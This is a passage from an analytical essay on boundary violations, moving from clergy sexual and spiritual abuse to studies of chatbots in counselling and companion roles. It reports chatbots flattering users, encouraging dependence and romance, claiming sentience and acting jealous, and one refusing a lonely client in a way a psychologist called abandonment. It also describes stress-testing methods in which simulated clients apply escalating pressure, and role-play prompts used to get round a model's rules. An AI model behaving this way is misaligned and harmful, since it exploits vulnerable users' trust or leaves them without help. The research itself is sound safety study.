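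Some offenders plan their misconduct, as the word "grooming" suggests. Garland also reports a classification by Grenz and Bell that includes two less calculating kinds of offender. The "wanderer" crosses the line during a crisis in his own life, and the "lover" falls in love with a member of his congregation. Friberg and Laaser, who had talked with many offenders, found that none fitted neatly into one category. A pastor who is in love may sincerely believe that God sent the woman to him, which could make him more persuasive than a cynic. Nobody knows how many of the pastors who follow Susan's pattern intend it from the beginning.

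### What religious authority adds to a therapist's power

When a pastor tells a congregant that God brought the two of them together, she has no way to check. She could ask another minister, but she would have to reveal the secret, and her own pastor is the person she has learned to trust about what God wants. By contrast, if a therapist tells a client that sex will help her, any other therapist can refute the claim.

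David Pooler, a professor of social work at Baylor who studies survivors, says in an interview (Jacobsen 2024, *Professor David Pooler*) that the pastor is "a proxy for God", so a woman who wants to say no feels that she would be going against God. Offenders encourage this by quoting scripture or claiming that the Holy Spirit has spoken to them. Mulvihill and colleagues use the term "reverential fear" for the awe that makes victims slow to recognise or report abuse.

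Religion also adds to the guilt. Many of these women believe that sex belongs only in marriage, so they have broken their own rule as well as been wronged by the pastor. Susan thinks she "tempted" her pastor. According to Pooler, some churches teach that women are responsible for controlling men's lust, and a congregation that believes this may readily agree with her. The doctrine of forgiveness can also prolong the abuse. Pooler describes pastors who admit that the relationship may not be what God wants but continue it, saying that God will forgive them both.

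A congregant abused by her pastor can lose her friends and her faith, as well as her job if the church employs her, while a patient who leaves an abusive therapist may still have her friends and faith. Garland describes congregations that blame and shun the woman, or press her to forgive before she has begun to recover. Garland's historical example is Henry Ward Beecher, a celebrated Congregational preacher in New York. In 1868, he began visiting Elizabeth Tilton, a friend's wife and a member of his church. When her husband brought charges, the church stood by Beecher and excommunicated those who had testified against him, including Tilton.

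A religious person would also normally turn to prayer and worship after a disaster, but now they remind her of the man who caused it. Garland writes that experts generally agree that abuse by spiritual leaders does more damage than other abuses of power. That is a reasonable clinical judgement, but she cites no study comparing victims of clergy with victims of therapists.

### Spiritual abuse without sex

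Spiritual abuse is the use of religious authority to control or harm someone, and it need not involve sex or money. Suppose a minister tells a woman that God wants her to stop seeing her sister, who has left the church, and that her doubts about this come from the devil. He has cut her off from a relative and taught her to distrust her own judgement.

One woman in Garland's review called her experience "soul rape". The physical relationship damaged her, but the spiritual violation troubled her more, which suggests that spiritual harm is distinct from sexual harm. Mulvihill and colleagues cite a study by Chowdhury of Muslims abused by religious authority figures. Its title quotes the belief that a person had to win these leaders' approval to reach God, and a leader who is seen that way can demand almost anything.

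In *The Urgent Need for Clergy Power Awareness*, Zamora (2026) places clergy power on a continuum, from leaders who share authority and welcome disagreement to those who silence dissent and block questions. Zamora adds that leaders may perpetuate spiritual abuse without realizing it where their community treats it as normal. A minister who sincerely believes what he says about the sister could still seriously harm the woman.

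Abuse can be hard to distinguish from strict religion, because most faiths ask their followers to do things they would rather not do. A monk who obeys his abbot is not usually a victim. Whether people can question a leader, consult somebody else or leave without punishment is probably a better guide than how much the leader asks of them. By that standard, the minister's worst act is what he says about her doubts, because it turns every objection she might have into evidence against her.

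### Vulnerance, or the power to wound

*Vulnerance of Pastoral Care* (Leimgruber, 2022) argues that the pastoral setting is itself a cause of abuse. Churches have tended instead to look for the cause in a bad priest or a fragile victim. Leimgruber, a Catholic theologian, thinks that every pastoral relationship contains "vulnerance", the capacity and readiness to wound, however kind the pastor. The theologian Hildegund Keul brought the term into theology from political science.

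Leimgruber's example is confession. The penitent reveals what she is most ashamed of, while the priest reveals nothing. Only he can grant absolution. They meet in a private place that he controls, where their meeting raises no suspicion, and they may address each other as father and child. None of this depends on the priest's character. Leimgruber concludes that pastors can handle the imbalance responsibly but cannot remove it, and that textbooks which describe pastoral care as a meeting of equals hide the danger.

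Many church rules protect "vulnerable adults", defined as people with a disability or some other condition that limits their ability to resist. This definition excludes a healthy woman who seeks counsel from a priest after a bereavement. She may become dependent on him during the counselling and leave it traumatised. She would then fit the definition, but too late for the rules to have protected her.

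Leimgruber's numerical evidence is weaker than her analysis. She relies on a German study in which three quarters of victims had a clerical or pastoral relationship with the accused, but those victims were minors. The figure also doesn't show that pastoral care is riskier than other contact with priests, since pastoral care may be how most people come to know a priest. And if every pastoral relationship has vulnerance, the concept can't be used to identify the dangerous ones. It is more useful for deciding which safeguards should apply to everybody, such as the changes some communities have made to rooms used for one-to-one conversations.

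Elders can dismiss clergy and wealthy members can make their lives miserable, so some people object that clergy are not really so powerful. Zamora grants that clergy face these pressures but replies that congregations more often protect a charismatic leader, who is hard to replace. Even a minister who is afraid of his elders may have great influence over a widow he counsels.

### Can an adult congregant consent?

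Leimgruber takes the strictest position, that no sexual contact within pastoral care can be consensual, even if the congregant starts it. Garland distinguishes consent from compliance and says a woman may go along with sex because she is afraid of losing the pastor's support and affirmation. Pooler argues that real consent requires an open conversation in which either person could say no, and he has never met a survivor who had one.

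Church officials have often treated relationships between clergy and adults as consensual. De Weger's Australian interviewees, who had reported Catholic clergy for misconduct, recall church representatives and lawyers doing so simply because the person was over 18. One woman says a psychologist told her it was just an affair between a boy and a girl in which "the boy was a priest". These are the complainants' own accounts, and the officials might remember the meetings differently.

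A more thoughtful objection appeared in 2017, in an online comment posted under the name of the Jesuit Michael Kelly on an earlier article by De Weger. The commenter said that falling in love was normal and that De Weger was confusing it with the criminal abuse of minors. The commenter added that many priests had taken vows of celibacy for bad reasons, and that falling in love had helped them to grow up. De Weger notes that a much more supportive comment later replaced this one.

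The objection is right that some relationships between clergy and congregants are loving and mutual. Chaves and Garland's narrower figure leaves out relationships that became public, and Pooler accepts that an unmarried pastor could have a relationship with a member of his church, though he advises against it and would want other people to monitor it. But the comment describes what falling in love did for the priest and leaves out its effect on the other person, who may have come to him for help with a failing marriage.

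Garland's distinction can't settle the matter alone, because people in ordinary relationships also agree to sex partly to keep someone's affection. A congregant's position is unusual because she stands to lose much more than affection, and because the man who wants sex with her also tells her what God thinks of it. Those pressures are strong in a case like Susan's, but much weaker for a woman who has never sought the pastor's guidance, often disagrees with his sermons and could easily move to another church. The claim that no congregant can consent is therefore too broad, though it is at least close to true for people receiving pastoral counselling.

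The risk of serious harm can be enough to justify a ban, as it is for therapists. Social work, Pooler's own profession, permanently forbids sex with former clients, even if the client was willing.

### Laws against exploiting spiritual dependence

Some American states have made such conduct a crime. Under the Texas Penal Code, which Zamora quotes, a clergyman commits sexual assault if he causes a person to take part in sex by exploiting that person's emotional dependency on him as a spiritual adviser. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that he used force or that the other person said no. A pastor who slept with a choir member who had never sought his guidance would probably not have committed this offence.

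In 2009 Baylor University counted two states with laws against clergy sexual misconduct with adults, Texas and Minnesota. By 2024 Pooler counted 13 and the District of Columbia, which matches a list from the podcast Safe to Hope. The counts may use different criteria, so they don't necessarily show that 11 states passed new laws in between. Pooler describes these laws as making it illegal to have sex with someone in one's congregation, but the Texas wording is narrower.

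Leimgruber would probably object to the Texas test because the woman has to prove that she was dependent, much as church rules require her to prove that she was vulnerable. An American Catholic model code that Leimgruber cites avoids this problem by forbidding pastoral counsellors any sexual intimacy with the people they counsel, even if it is consensual. A complainant then needs to show only that the counselling and the sex took place. That rule suits a church, where the penalty may be the loss of a post, but a criminal court can send a man to prison and so has better reason to require proof that he exploited her.

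## Do chatbots drift across boundaries in long conversations?

Chatbots that start a conversation within professional limits often cross them later if the user keeps pressing. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which one language model plays a distressed person and another answers. These tests don't show whether early concessions cause later ones, as some clinicians believe happens with therapists. A chatbot might also cross a limit late in a conversation just because the user asks for the most then.

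### Fifty simulated patients

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested three chatbots with 50 fictional psychiatric patients. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote the patients' profiles, played the patients and judged the replies. Each conversation lasted up to 20 turns, where a turn is one message from the patient and one reply, and it ended at the first breach. The judge looked for six kinds of breach:

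- an absolute guarantee, such as telling the patient he will definitely be fine
- taking on a professional role, such as doctor or case manager
- encouraging dependence or exclusivity
- confirming a harmful belief
- approving of self-harm
- giving direct medical advice

Some patients followed a fixed script that began with everyday worries and became more demanding whatever the chatbot said. For the others, GPT-5.2 checked each chatbot reply for signs of yielding and pressed harder on those points. The table shows the share of conversations that ended in a breach and the mean number of turns to a breach.

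| Model | Breaches, fixed script | Turns, fixed script | Breaches, adaptive | Turns, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 88% | 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 88% | 6.25 |
| Grok 3 | 78% | 8.69 | 88% | 4.02 |
| All three | 87.3% | 9.21 | 88% | 4.64 |

Adaptive patients produced about as many breaches as scripted ones, but in half the time. One adaptive patient was a newly sober man of 29 who distrusted the health system and wanted the chatbot to act as his private sponsor. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed to "nightly, strict, and confidential" check-ins, even though it also told him that it could not message him first or notice if he missed one.

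About half of the breaches were absolute guarantees. These are bad practice with anxious patients because they can reinforce a habit of seeking reassurance, but they don't give the chatbot a second role in the patient's life. Professional role-taking made up 20.5% of breaches, and dependence or exclusivity made up 12.1%. So only about a third of the breaches resemble the steps by which therapists and clergy become involved with the people they help.

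The average of nine turns under the fixed script may mostly reflect the script rather than gradual erosion. In one profile, the first six rounds cover café shifts, tips and a roommate, so the chatbot has little opportunity to breach a boundary until later. To show that the small talk weakened the boundary, the researchers would have needed to make the same demand at the start of a fresh conversation and compare the replies, but they did not. The adaptive results suggest that well-aimed pressure matters more than conversation length.

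### Failures after a good first reply

A larger test measured the first reply separately. In *When Support Crosses the Line*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) drew 106 principles from five Chinese laws and professional documents and used them to build MindEth-Bench, a set of 1,058 scenarios in Chinese. In each scenario, a simulated client asks for something that would lead a counsellor to break one of the principles, then applies pressure for up to 15 turns. The conversation ends if an automated judge finds a violation.

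Wang and colleagues report three rates. If *N* is the number of scenarios, *F* the number with any violation and *F*₁ the number with a violation in the first reply, then:

First-turn rate = *F*₁ ÷ *N*

Overall rate = *F* ÷ *N*

Later-turn rate = (*F* − *F*₁) ÷ (*N* − *F*₁)

The later-turn rate excludes scenarios in which the model committed a violation in its first reply. GPT-5.5, the best of the nine models, did so in 79 of the 1,058 scenarios (7.47%). It committed a violation later in 249 of the other 979 (25.43%), bringing the total to 328 (31.00%). Checking only first replies would have missed about three quarters of the scenarios in which it failed.

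| Model | First-turn rate | Overall rate | Later-turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.47% | 31.00% | 25.43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.04% | 51.98% | 44.78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.55% | 53.40% | 40.60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.51% | 55.77% | 44.35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.11% | 65.78% | 51.73% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.57% | 71.55% | 62.28% |
| SoulChat (counselling model) | 28.17% | 77.60% | 68.82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.14% | 81.38% | 72.56% |
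| ChatCounselor (counselling model) | 66.73% | 94.14% | 82.39% |

A high later-turn rate doesn't prove that a model's resistance wears down, because a longer conversation also gives it more chances to fail. Suppose GPT-5.5 had run the same 7.47% risk at each of the 14 remaining turns:

1 − (1 − 0.0747)¹⁴ ≈ 0.66

It would then have failed in about 66% of the scenarios that began well. The actual figure was 25.43%, or about 2% per turn. Some of that fall is expected, because the scenarios most likely to cause a failure had already ended at the first turn. But there is no sign in the figures that the risk rises as the conversation goes on, and Wang and colleagues say their results do not show an effect of length.

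Many of the failures also happened too quickly to count as erosion. The seven models other than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 produced 5,286 violations, 3,064 of them in the first or second turn. In the longer conversations, the most common pattern was a jump straight from a full or partial refusal to doing what the client wanted. For example, Qwen3-14B first declined to write an authoritative report using a psychological test with no local validation. Two turns later, the client mentioned a deadline and the model agreed.

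Gradual slides happened too. Qwen3-8B began by saying that it could not determine whether a client had a mental disorder. It then offered general information, described the client's symptoms, and finally concluded that they matched a psychological disorder and that no hospital visit was necessary. Gutheil and Gabbard think therapists who offend usually slide this way, but sudden jumps were more common in these models.

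The failure rates also depend heavily on how the simulated client's pressure is chosen. Before each message, a search program tried out up to 20 possible exchanges and favoured the kinds of pressure that seemed most likely to produce a violation. Against Qwen3-32B, this method found violations in 55.7% of scenarios, compared with 31.0% when the kind of pressure was chosen at random. The later-turn rate fell even more, from 44.3% to 13.2%. Few real clients plan a conversation so thoroughly, so the rates from random selection are probably a better guide to how often an ordinary persistent person would encounter violations.

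On the 129 scenarios about professional boundaries and multiple relationships, the same seven models had an overall violation rate of 58.58%. This was the second-lowest rate of the eight areas, after confidentiality at 50.86%, while consent, service arrangements and crisis management reached 86.86%. Wang and colleagues think that models handle explicit prohibitions better than duties that depend on context. That is mildly encouraging for companion AI, although a violation rate above 50% would be unacceptable in a licensed counsellor.

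The two counselling models, SoulChat and ChatCounselor, did badly. Two thirds of ChatCounselor's first replies contained a violation. Wang and colleagues write that the specialised models did worse than the general-purpose open-weight ones (models that anyone can download), but Llama-3.1-8B had a higher overall violation rate than SoulChat. They also didn't test the models from which SoulChat and ChatCounselor were made, so the results can't isolate the effect of the counselling training. The results do show that such training doesn't guarantee a counsellor's restraint. SoulChat's developers trained it for empathy, listening and comfort, and none of these teaches a model when to refuse.

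Two experts checked the automated judge on 100 conversations. They agreed in 92% of cases, and the judge matched their final verdict in 87.0%. About one in eleven of the violations it reported was a false alarm. The judge counted any ethical violation, including those outside the area a scenario was meant to test. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's violations were entirely outside that area.

### What practitioners noticed

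Benchmarks find only the problems their designers thought of. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues), a study led from Brown University, instead draws on practitioners' observations. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors instructed chatbots to use cognitive behavioural therapy and acted as their clients in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists reviewed 27 more sessions, in which a chatbot answered clients' messages from published counselling transcripts.

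The researchers grouped what the practitioners reported into 15 kinds of ethical violation under five themes: poor adaptation to the client's circumstances, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, discrimination, and poor handling of crises. Several of these violations concern boundaries. Chatbots agreed too readily with clients. When one client said she felt her father wished she had never been born, the chatbot dwelt on how heavy a burden this was. All three psychologists thought this response had strengthened a belief that a therapist would have questioned. In another session, a chatbot addressed a grieving client as "dear friend". The researchers call this a pseudo-therapeutic alliance, because the client may come to rely on a bond that the chatbot cannot feel.

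Some of these judgements are open to dispute. The practitioners counted phrases such as "I understand" as deceptive, reasoning that a chatbot has no self that could understand. By that standard, almost any warm reply is a violation, including many that comfort people without harming them.

The practitioners also saw chatbots fail by refusing to help. When a client said she felt lonely and depressed, a chatbot replied that it couldn't help and that she should talk to a professional or someone she trusted. It gave no crisis line, and a psychologist called the reply abandonment. A model that refused every difficult request would get a perfect score on a test of drift, but it would treat clients much as Greenson's trainee treated the mother of the sick baby.

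The Brown study can't show whether chatbots drift. In the sessions the psychologists reviewed, the client's messages came from an old transcript, so they couldn't respond to anything the chatbot said. The models were also old, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.

### Newer models

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that were free to use in April 2026. A simulated user began with an ordinary request, such as help with homework, and then became attached to the chatbot, depended on it, treated it as human, or did all three at once. In a control condition, the same simulated user stayed detached. The study produced 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. Automated judges scored each reply from 0, for maintaining a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the user's attachment.

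When the user did all three, six of the eight models scored clearly higher than in the control condition. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored low throughout and were below 0.5 at the twelfth turn. By then, Gemini 3 Flash and both Grok models scored above 1.5. At the tenth turn of one conversation, Gemini 3 Flash told a widower that he was "never 'gone'" from its perspective. GPT-5 scored somewhat higher than in its control condition but hardly changed from turn to turn. Language models therefore don't inevitably drift, at least over 12 turns.

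The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the effects. Claude Sonnet 4 both played the user and served as the main judge, so it might have favoured Claude models, but the second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models almost identically. The judges disagreed on 10 of the 24 comparisons that tested one kind of pressure at a time, including seven where they disagreed about whether pressure had raised or lowered the score. Most of this disagreement comes from how they used the scale. The main judge gave a 0 to about half of all replies, while GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to fewer than one in ten and usually gave a 1.

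*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in 48,540 six-turn conversations. The models avoided the harmful behaviour under test in only 53.1% of evaluations. The benchmark's 809 measures also cover subjects such as learning, privacy and money, so the other 46.9% is not a rate of boundary violations.

OpenAI's models show signs of improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found less sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, though the amount was still substantial. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update that cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%, and OpenAI added a test for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the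 danger emerges from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Drift creates this kind of danger, but OpenAI's claim covers severe harm in general, not companionship or counselling specifically.

### What simulated users and automated judges cannot show

A simulated user does not give up unless its instructions allow it. In the CoMPASS study, if a chatbot suggested professional help or talking to friends, the simulated user had to keep escalating and could not change its mind. A real person might take the advice, or lose interest and stop. The failure rates in such tests therefore measure how models respond to unusual persistence, not how often ordinary users get the same replies.

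The tests may also miss harm because they are short. People confide in chatbots for months, and many products remember earlier conversations. Singh and colleagues extended one conversation with an older Grok model to 36 turns, and by the end the model was calling the user "my beloved" and pledging "unwavering devotion". This is only one conversation, but it suggests that some models would have drifted further if the 12-turn tests had been longer.

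A judge can spot boundary crossings in a simulated conversation but can't tell which would be violations with a real user, because nobody in a simulation can be hurt. A chatbot's promise that "I'll always be here" could comfort one lonely man for an evening and persuade another to stop answering his sister's calls.

Automated judges also make errors, which may be hard to notice when one model has several roles. In Cheng's study, GPT-5.2 created the simulated patients, played them and graded the replies, so a mistaken assumption about how patients talk could affect all three steps. In MindEth-Bench, Qwen3-32B was the client, the judge and one of the models being tested.

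Researchers also usually send test messages through an API, a connection meant for programmers, instead of the app that the public uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between the two. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) avoided this problem by testing Replika itself, in 1,674 dialogues with simulated users. Replika often mirrored or normalised what troubled users told it about self-harm, restricting food or violent fantasies.

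### Real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people reportedly harmed psychologically by their use of chatbots. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages.

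These logs confirm that chatbots return users' advances in real use. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose people who had come to harm, and about four fifths of the conversations used the older GPT-4o. Romantic conversations may be longer because romance keeps people talking, or because people who are already absorbed in a conversation are more inclined to turn it romantic.

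Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a less extreme group in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They read conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, and found behaviour associated with emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations but signs of harm in only 10.5%. Their definition of this behaviour is broad, since it includes treating the AI as a genuine companion. Five conversations contained 60.7% of the messages that showed it. If intense relationships are this concentrated, an average over all users will be of little use for understanding the people most at risk.

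Neither study tracks how a chatbot's limits change over months with the same person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed a large number of real conversations with Claude, but it used measures that apply to a single transcript. If a chatbot became slightly more intimate each week, every transcript might look acceptable by itself.

### Why a model might drift

Training is a likely cause. Developers usually refine a model using people's ratings of its replies, and people often prefer to hear that they are right or that everything will be fine. The model can therefore learn sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When a frightened patient asks for a guarantee, giving one is the reply most likely to please him, however many times he asks. The CoMPASS results partly support this explanation. Large and small models from the same company behaved much more like each other than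 like models from other companies, so differences in training probably matter more than size.

The conversation also affects how a model behaves, because the model bases each reply on everything said so far. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three open-weight models in *The Assistant Axis*. They identified a pattern of internal activity that separates a model's usual character, a helpful assistant, from the other characters it can play, and measured it through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or probed the AI's own nature, even though nobody was trying to make them break their rules.

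Models that had moved further from the assistant character were more likely to answer a harmful question afterwards. In two of the models, Lu and colleagues kept the internal activity within its normal range. Harmful replies to prompts that used role-play to get round the rules then fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of ability on other tasks. This suggests that the change of character helps cause the harmful replies.

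However, the same study found little sign that drift accelerates. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in how far a model was from its assistant character, and it mattered more than the model's position one turn earlier. A chatbot that seems to have drifted may therefore be responding to how emotional the user has become. If so, it might recover as soon as the subject changes, whereas a therapist who has fallen in love with a patient will not. But what the user writes also depends on the chatbot's earlier replies.

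A third possible cause is that concessions build on each other. Once a transcript contains a promise to be there every night, another affectionate reply fits it better than a retraction. Singh and colleagues describe an earlier test called AnthroBench, in which a simulated user talked with a chatbot for five turns without deliberately pressuring it. Humanlike behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings, was more likely in a reply if the previous reply had also shown it. Accumulating concessions could explain this, but it could also happen because a user who is warm in one message is usually warm in the next.

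Researchers could separate these explanations by taking a transcript in which the chatbot made a promise, replacing the promise with a kind refusal, and sending the user's next message unchanged. If the chatbot then gave way less often, the earlier promise must have mattered. Researchers can't run this experiment with a therapist because they can't repeat a session with only one reply changed.

### Who leads

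Susan's pastor chose each step himself, whereas in the simulations the user chooses most of the steps and the chatbot goes along with them. The chatbot's behavior more closely resembles that of a therapist who returns a patient's advance. The therapist is still responsible for that breach, so anyone who holds chatbots to a professional standard can't excuse their failures on the grounds that the user pushed.

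In most of the simulations, the user leads because the designers wrote them that way. CoMPASS, for example, doesn't test whether a chatbot would start a romance unprompted. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people describe AI companions that did take the lead. One woman said her companion "turns every topic into something sexual" and told her their relationship had already reached that stage. She said it also accused her of being unfaithful and repeatedly made her explain herself. Another companion told a woman not to wear a certain dress to a party. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, also found simulated jealousy, neediness and unwanted romantic or sexual escalation.

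These are users' own accounts, and people who had a bad experience may be more willing to be interviewed. Still, the accounts describe behavior that the tests of general assistants were not designed to detect. A companion that tells a user their relationship has "already reached that stage" is redefining what is normal between them, much as Garland's offenders did. It could do this without desire or a plan, for instance because its training included a lot of romantic fiction or because its maker wanted a product that flirts.

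## Can an AI system have a dual relationship with its user?

A chatbot that flirts with someone who came to it for advice has taken on a second role towards that person. The company that runs the chatbot has further roles because it sells the subscription and stores the transcript. Psychologists treat a second role as a hazard even when nobody intends harm. Their reasons apply to some of the roles a chatbot plays in conversation, but they apply better to the company's roles.

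### The rule for psychologists

Under standard 3.05 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, a psychologist has a multiple relationship when they have a professional role and another role with the same person at the same time. A relationship with someone close to the client also counts, as does a promise of another relationship in the future. Psychologists must avoid multiple relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, competence or effectiveness, or that risk exploiting or harming the client. Multiple relationships that carry no such risk are not unethical.

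A psychologist can therefore break the rule before anything goes wrong. If he hires a client as his bookkeeper, he is judged by what he could have foreseen when he hired her, even if she turns out to enjoy the job. Koocher and Keith-Spiegel (2010), in *Boundary Crossings and the Ethics of Multiple Role Relationships*, doubt that therapists foresee such problems well. They remark that if therapists did, they would have the lowest divorce rate of any profession. The two psychologists think nothing can justify a sexual or business relationship with a current client.

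The code binds psychologists, not software companies. Under a draft revision, the APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), psychologists who help create conversational AI would be expected to make reasonable efforts to keep it in line with the code's principles. The revision was still a draft when the association met in August 2026, according to the APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*. Even if the association adopts it, the revision would affect a chatbot company only through the psychologists who work there, so the code is useful for AI mainly for its reasoning.

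### Why roles clash

In 1988, the psychologist Karen Kitchener explained the danger of dual relationships using role theory, which studies how people expect someone in a given position to behave. *Avoiding Exploitive Dual Relationships* (Gottlieb, 1993) summarises her account. Harm becomes more likely as expectations of the two roles grow less compatible. As the roles' obligations diverge, the professional is more likely to lose objectivity and have divided loyalties. The more power and prestige the professional has compared with the client, the easier it is to exploit the client.

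Gottlieb describes a case in which a former client's expectations caused the harm. A psychologist treated a woman in her early twenties for six months. Two years later they met at a social gathering, and she suggested becoming friends. He warned her that he might then be unable to treat her again, and she agreed to accept a referral if she ever needed help. The friendship faded. More than a year later she phoned and asked for his professional help. He declined, reminded her of their conversation and offered a referral, and she hung up, furious. Despite his warning, she still expected him to be available as her psychologist when she needed him.

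Koocher and Keith-Spiegel describe a therapist whose obligations diverged after he sold a car to a client. It needed several repairs, and she asked for some of her money back. As her therapist, he should have wanted to know why she was upset, but he had money at stake and told her she must have caused the damage herself. She sued him and won. Someone who needs therapy is also in a weak position to negotiate with the therapist. In another of their cases, a therapist let a client with little money pay in landscaping work, but credited so little for it that one weekly session took almost ten hours of labour to pay for.

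### What therapists accept and what they do

Borys and Pope were mainly interested in nonsexual roles in their 1989 survey, the one with the lowest rates of sex with clients. The table compares what half of the therapists judged to be ethical with the conduct the other half reported.

| Act | Never ethical | Had done it with at least one client |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a product to a client | 71% | 2% |
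| Inviting clients to a party or social event | 64% | 7% |
| Treating an employee | 58% | 12% |
| Employing a client | 50% | 8% |
| Buying goods or services from a client | 37% | 22% |
| Accepting goods or services as payment | 21% | 17% |
| Becoming friends after therapy ends | 15% | 30% |
| Treating a client's relative, friend or lover | 13% | 61% |

Nearly twice as many therapists condemned selling things to clients as condemned buying things from them. This is probably because a seller can profit from the client's trust, although a therapist who buys may also get too good a bargain. Slightly more therapists ruled out selling a product than the 68% who ruled out sex with a former client.

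Borys and Pope warn that professional norms are not the same as ethical standards, and these norms are more than thirty years old. But hardly anyone in the survey had sold a client anything, so therapists seem to have followed the rule against selling to clients as well as endorsed it.

### Roles that merge in the conversation

*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, quotes a user whose companion runs on Claude. The user writes that in every conversation the companion has to choose between being Claude, a helpful assistant, and being "Aiden—my lover, my husband who is AI". The user has noticed the problem Kitchener described. If the user asks about quitting a job, a good assistant points out the risks, while a devoted husband in a romance might promise that everything will work out.

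Users also bring expectations from human relationships to AI companions, though nothing in the product supports those expectations. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) finds no settled conventions for what a companion may do or whether it should be a permanent part of someone's life. One participant was confused when her companion broke her expectations of commitment during a role-played date, and she said it had "no sense of boundaries with the opposite sex".

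A romantic role can also make a companion's advice less reliable. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a woman whose companion asked why she had another man when she told it about her boyfriend. She began calling him "my boy best friend", which got a slightly better reaction. When she travelled to his city, the companion sent phone notifications asking why she was with a person instead of with it. If she then asked it whether to move in with him, she would be seeking advice from a system that was acting as his jealous rival. She had also learned to disguise the relationship, so even an impartial adviser would have been working from false information.

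Companies can't easily prevent dual relationships by giving each product one role, because many users will also treat a companion as a counsellor, whatever its role. *Frictionless Love* (2026) examined companions that people treated as a soulmate, a twin, a philosopher or a guide. Users sought romance more from soulmates and knowledge more from philosophers and guides, but support was the main reason for using all of them.

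A chatbot may also take on a role that its makers never intended. *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the role someone assigns to an AI system from the role it performs. Its example is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association offered in 2023 to support people with eating disorders. Tessa directed users to restrict calories and monitor their weight, as a weight-loss coach might, and the association took it offline.

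Some changes of role are harmless. Ting and colleagues classified what supporters did in 7,515 conversations, using small-scale roles such as affirming, reflecting and directing. In conversations between two humans, the supporter's role changed from one turn to the next 62% of the time, so moving from comfort to advice and back is normal. The figure for conversations labelled human-AI was 36%, but this may be weak evidence about chatbots, because in the largest set of those conversations the counsellor was human and a language model had rewritten the client's words.

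Kitchener's explanation only partly fits the chatbot itself. The user's incompatible expectations are real, because the user is human. Divided loyalty is harder to find, since a language model has no obligations of its own, though conflicting instructions can still influence its replies in different ways.

The rule about people close to a client addresses a problem that an AI system may not have. A husband and wife may each tell ChatGPT about the same quarrel on the same evening. A therapist who treated them separately would go into his session knowing what she had said in confidence. ChatGPT would not, if the couple have separate accounts and the model has no access to one while answering the other. It may still encourage them to blame each other, but that would be because it agrees too readily with each user, not because it has two clients.

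### Roles that belong to the company

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that discussions of how an AI should treat its user tend to neglect the developer. The developer decides what the system remembers, what personality it has and how hard it tries to hold a user's attention, and can change any of these later. A user can't inspect the training data or check whether the system works in their interest. The company has the obligations, interests and power that the chatbot mostly lacks.

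The company's most obvious role is as a seller. Replika has offered friendship for free and sold romantic relationships through a paid subscription. A psychologist who promised to become a client's lover once the client moved to a more expensive plan would break standard 3.05 just by making that promise.

Therapists also charge for their time, but their fee isn't considered a dual relationship because it pays for the therapy itself and the client knows about it from the beginning. Borys and Pope found that therapists disapproved much more of financial arrangements beyond the fee. A flat monthly subscription is much like a fee, while offering an upgrade during a confession is more like a therapist selling a client a car. Subscriptions still raise some concern, because a company that charges by the month gains when people stay, as does a therapist who charges by the hour.

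Companies also collect intimate data. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the advertisements they see, but not conversations about certain subjects, including health, religion and sexual orientation. Marriage and bereavement were not among the excluded subjects. A company can also use what it has learned about someone elsewhere to decide what a chatbot tells them. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from a privacy organisation, would restrict this.

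Advertising money gives a company a reason to change the advice its chatbot gives. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and said they would not influence its answers. If OpenAI keeps that promise, the conflict is much smaller. But *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a chatbot could favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge, and a user who receives one answer has no unsponsored answer to compare it with.

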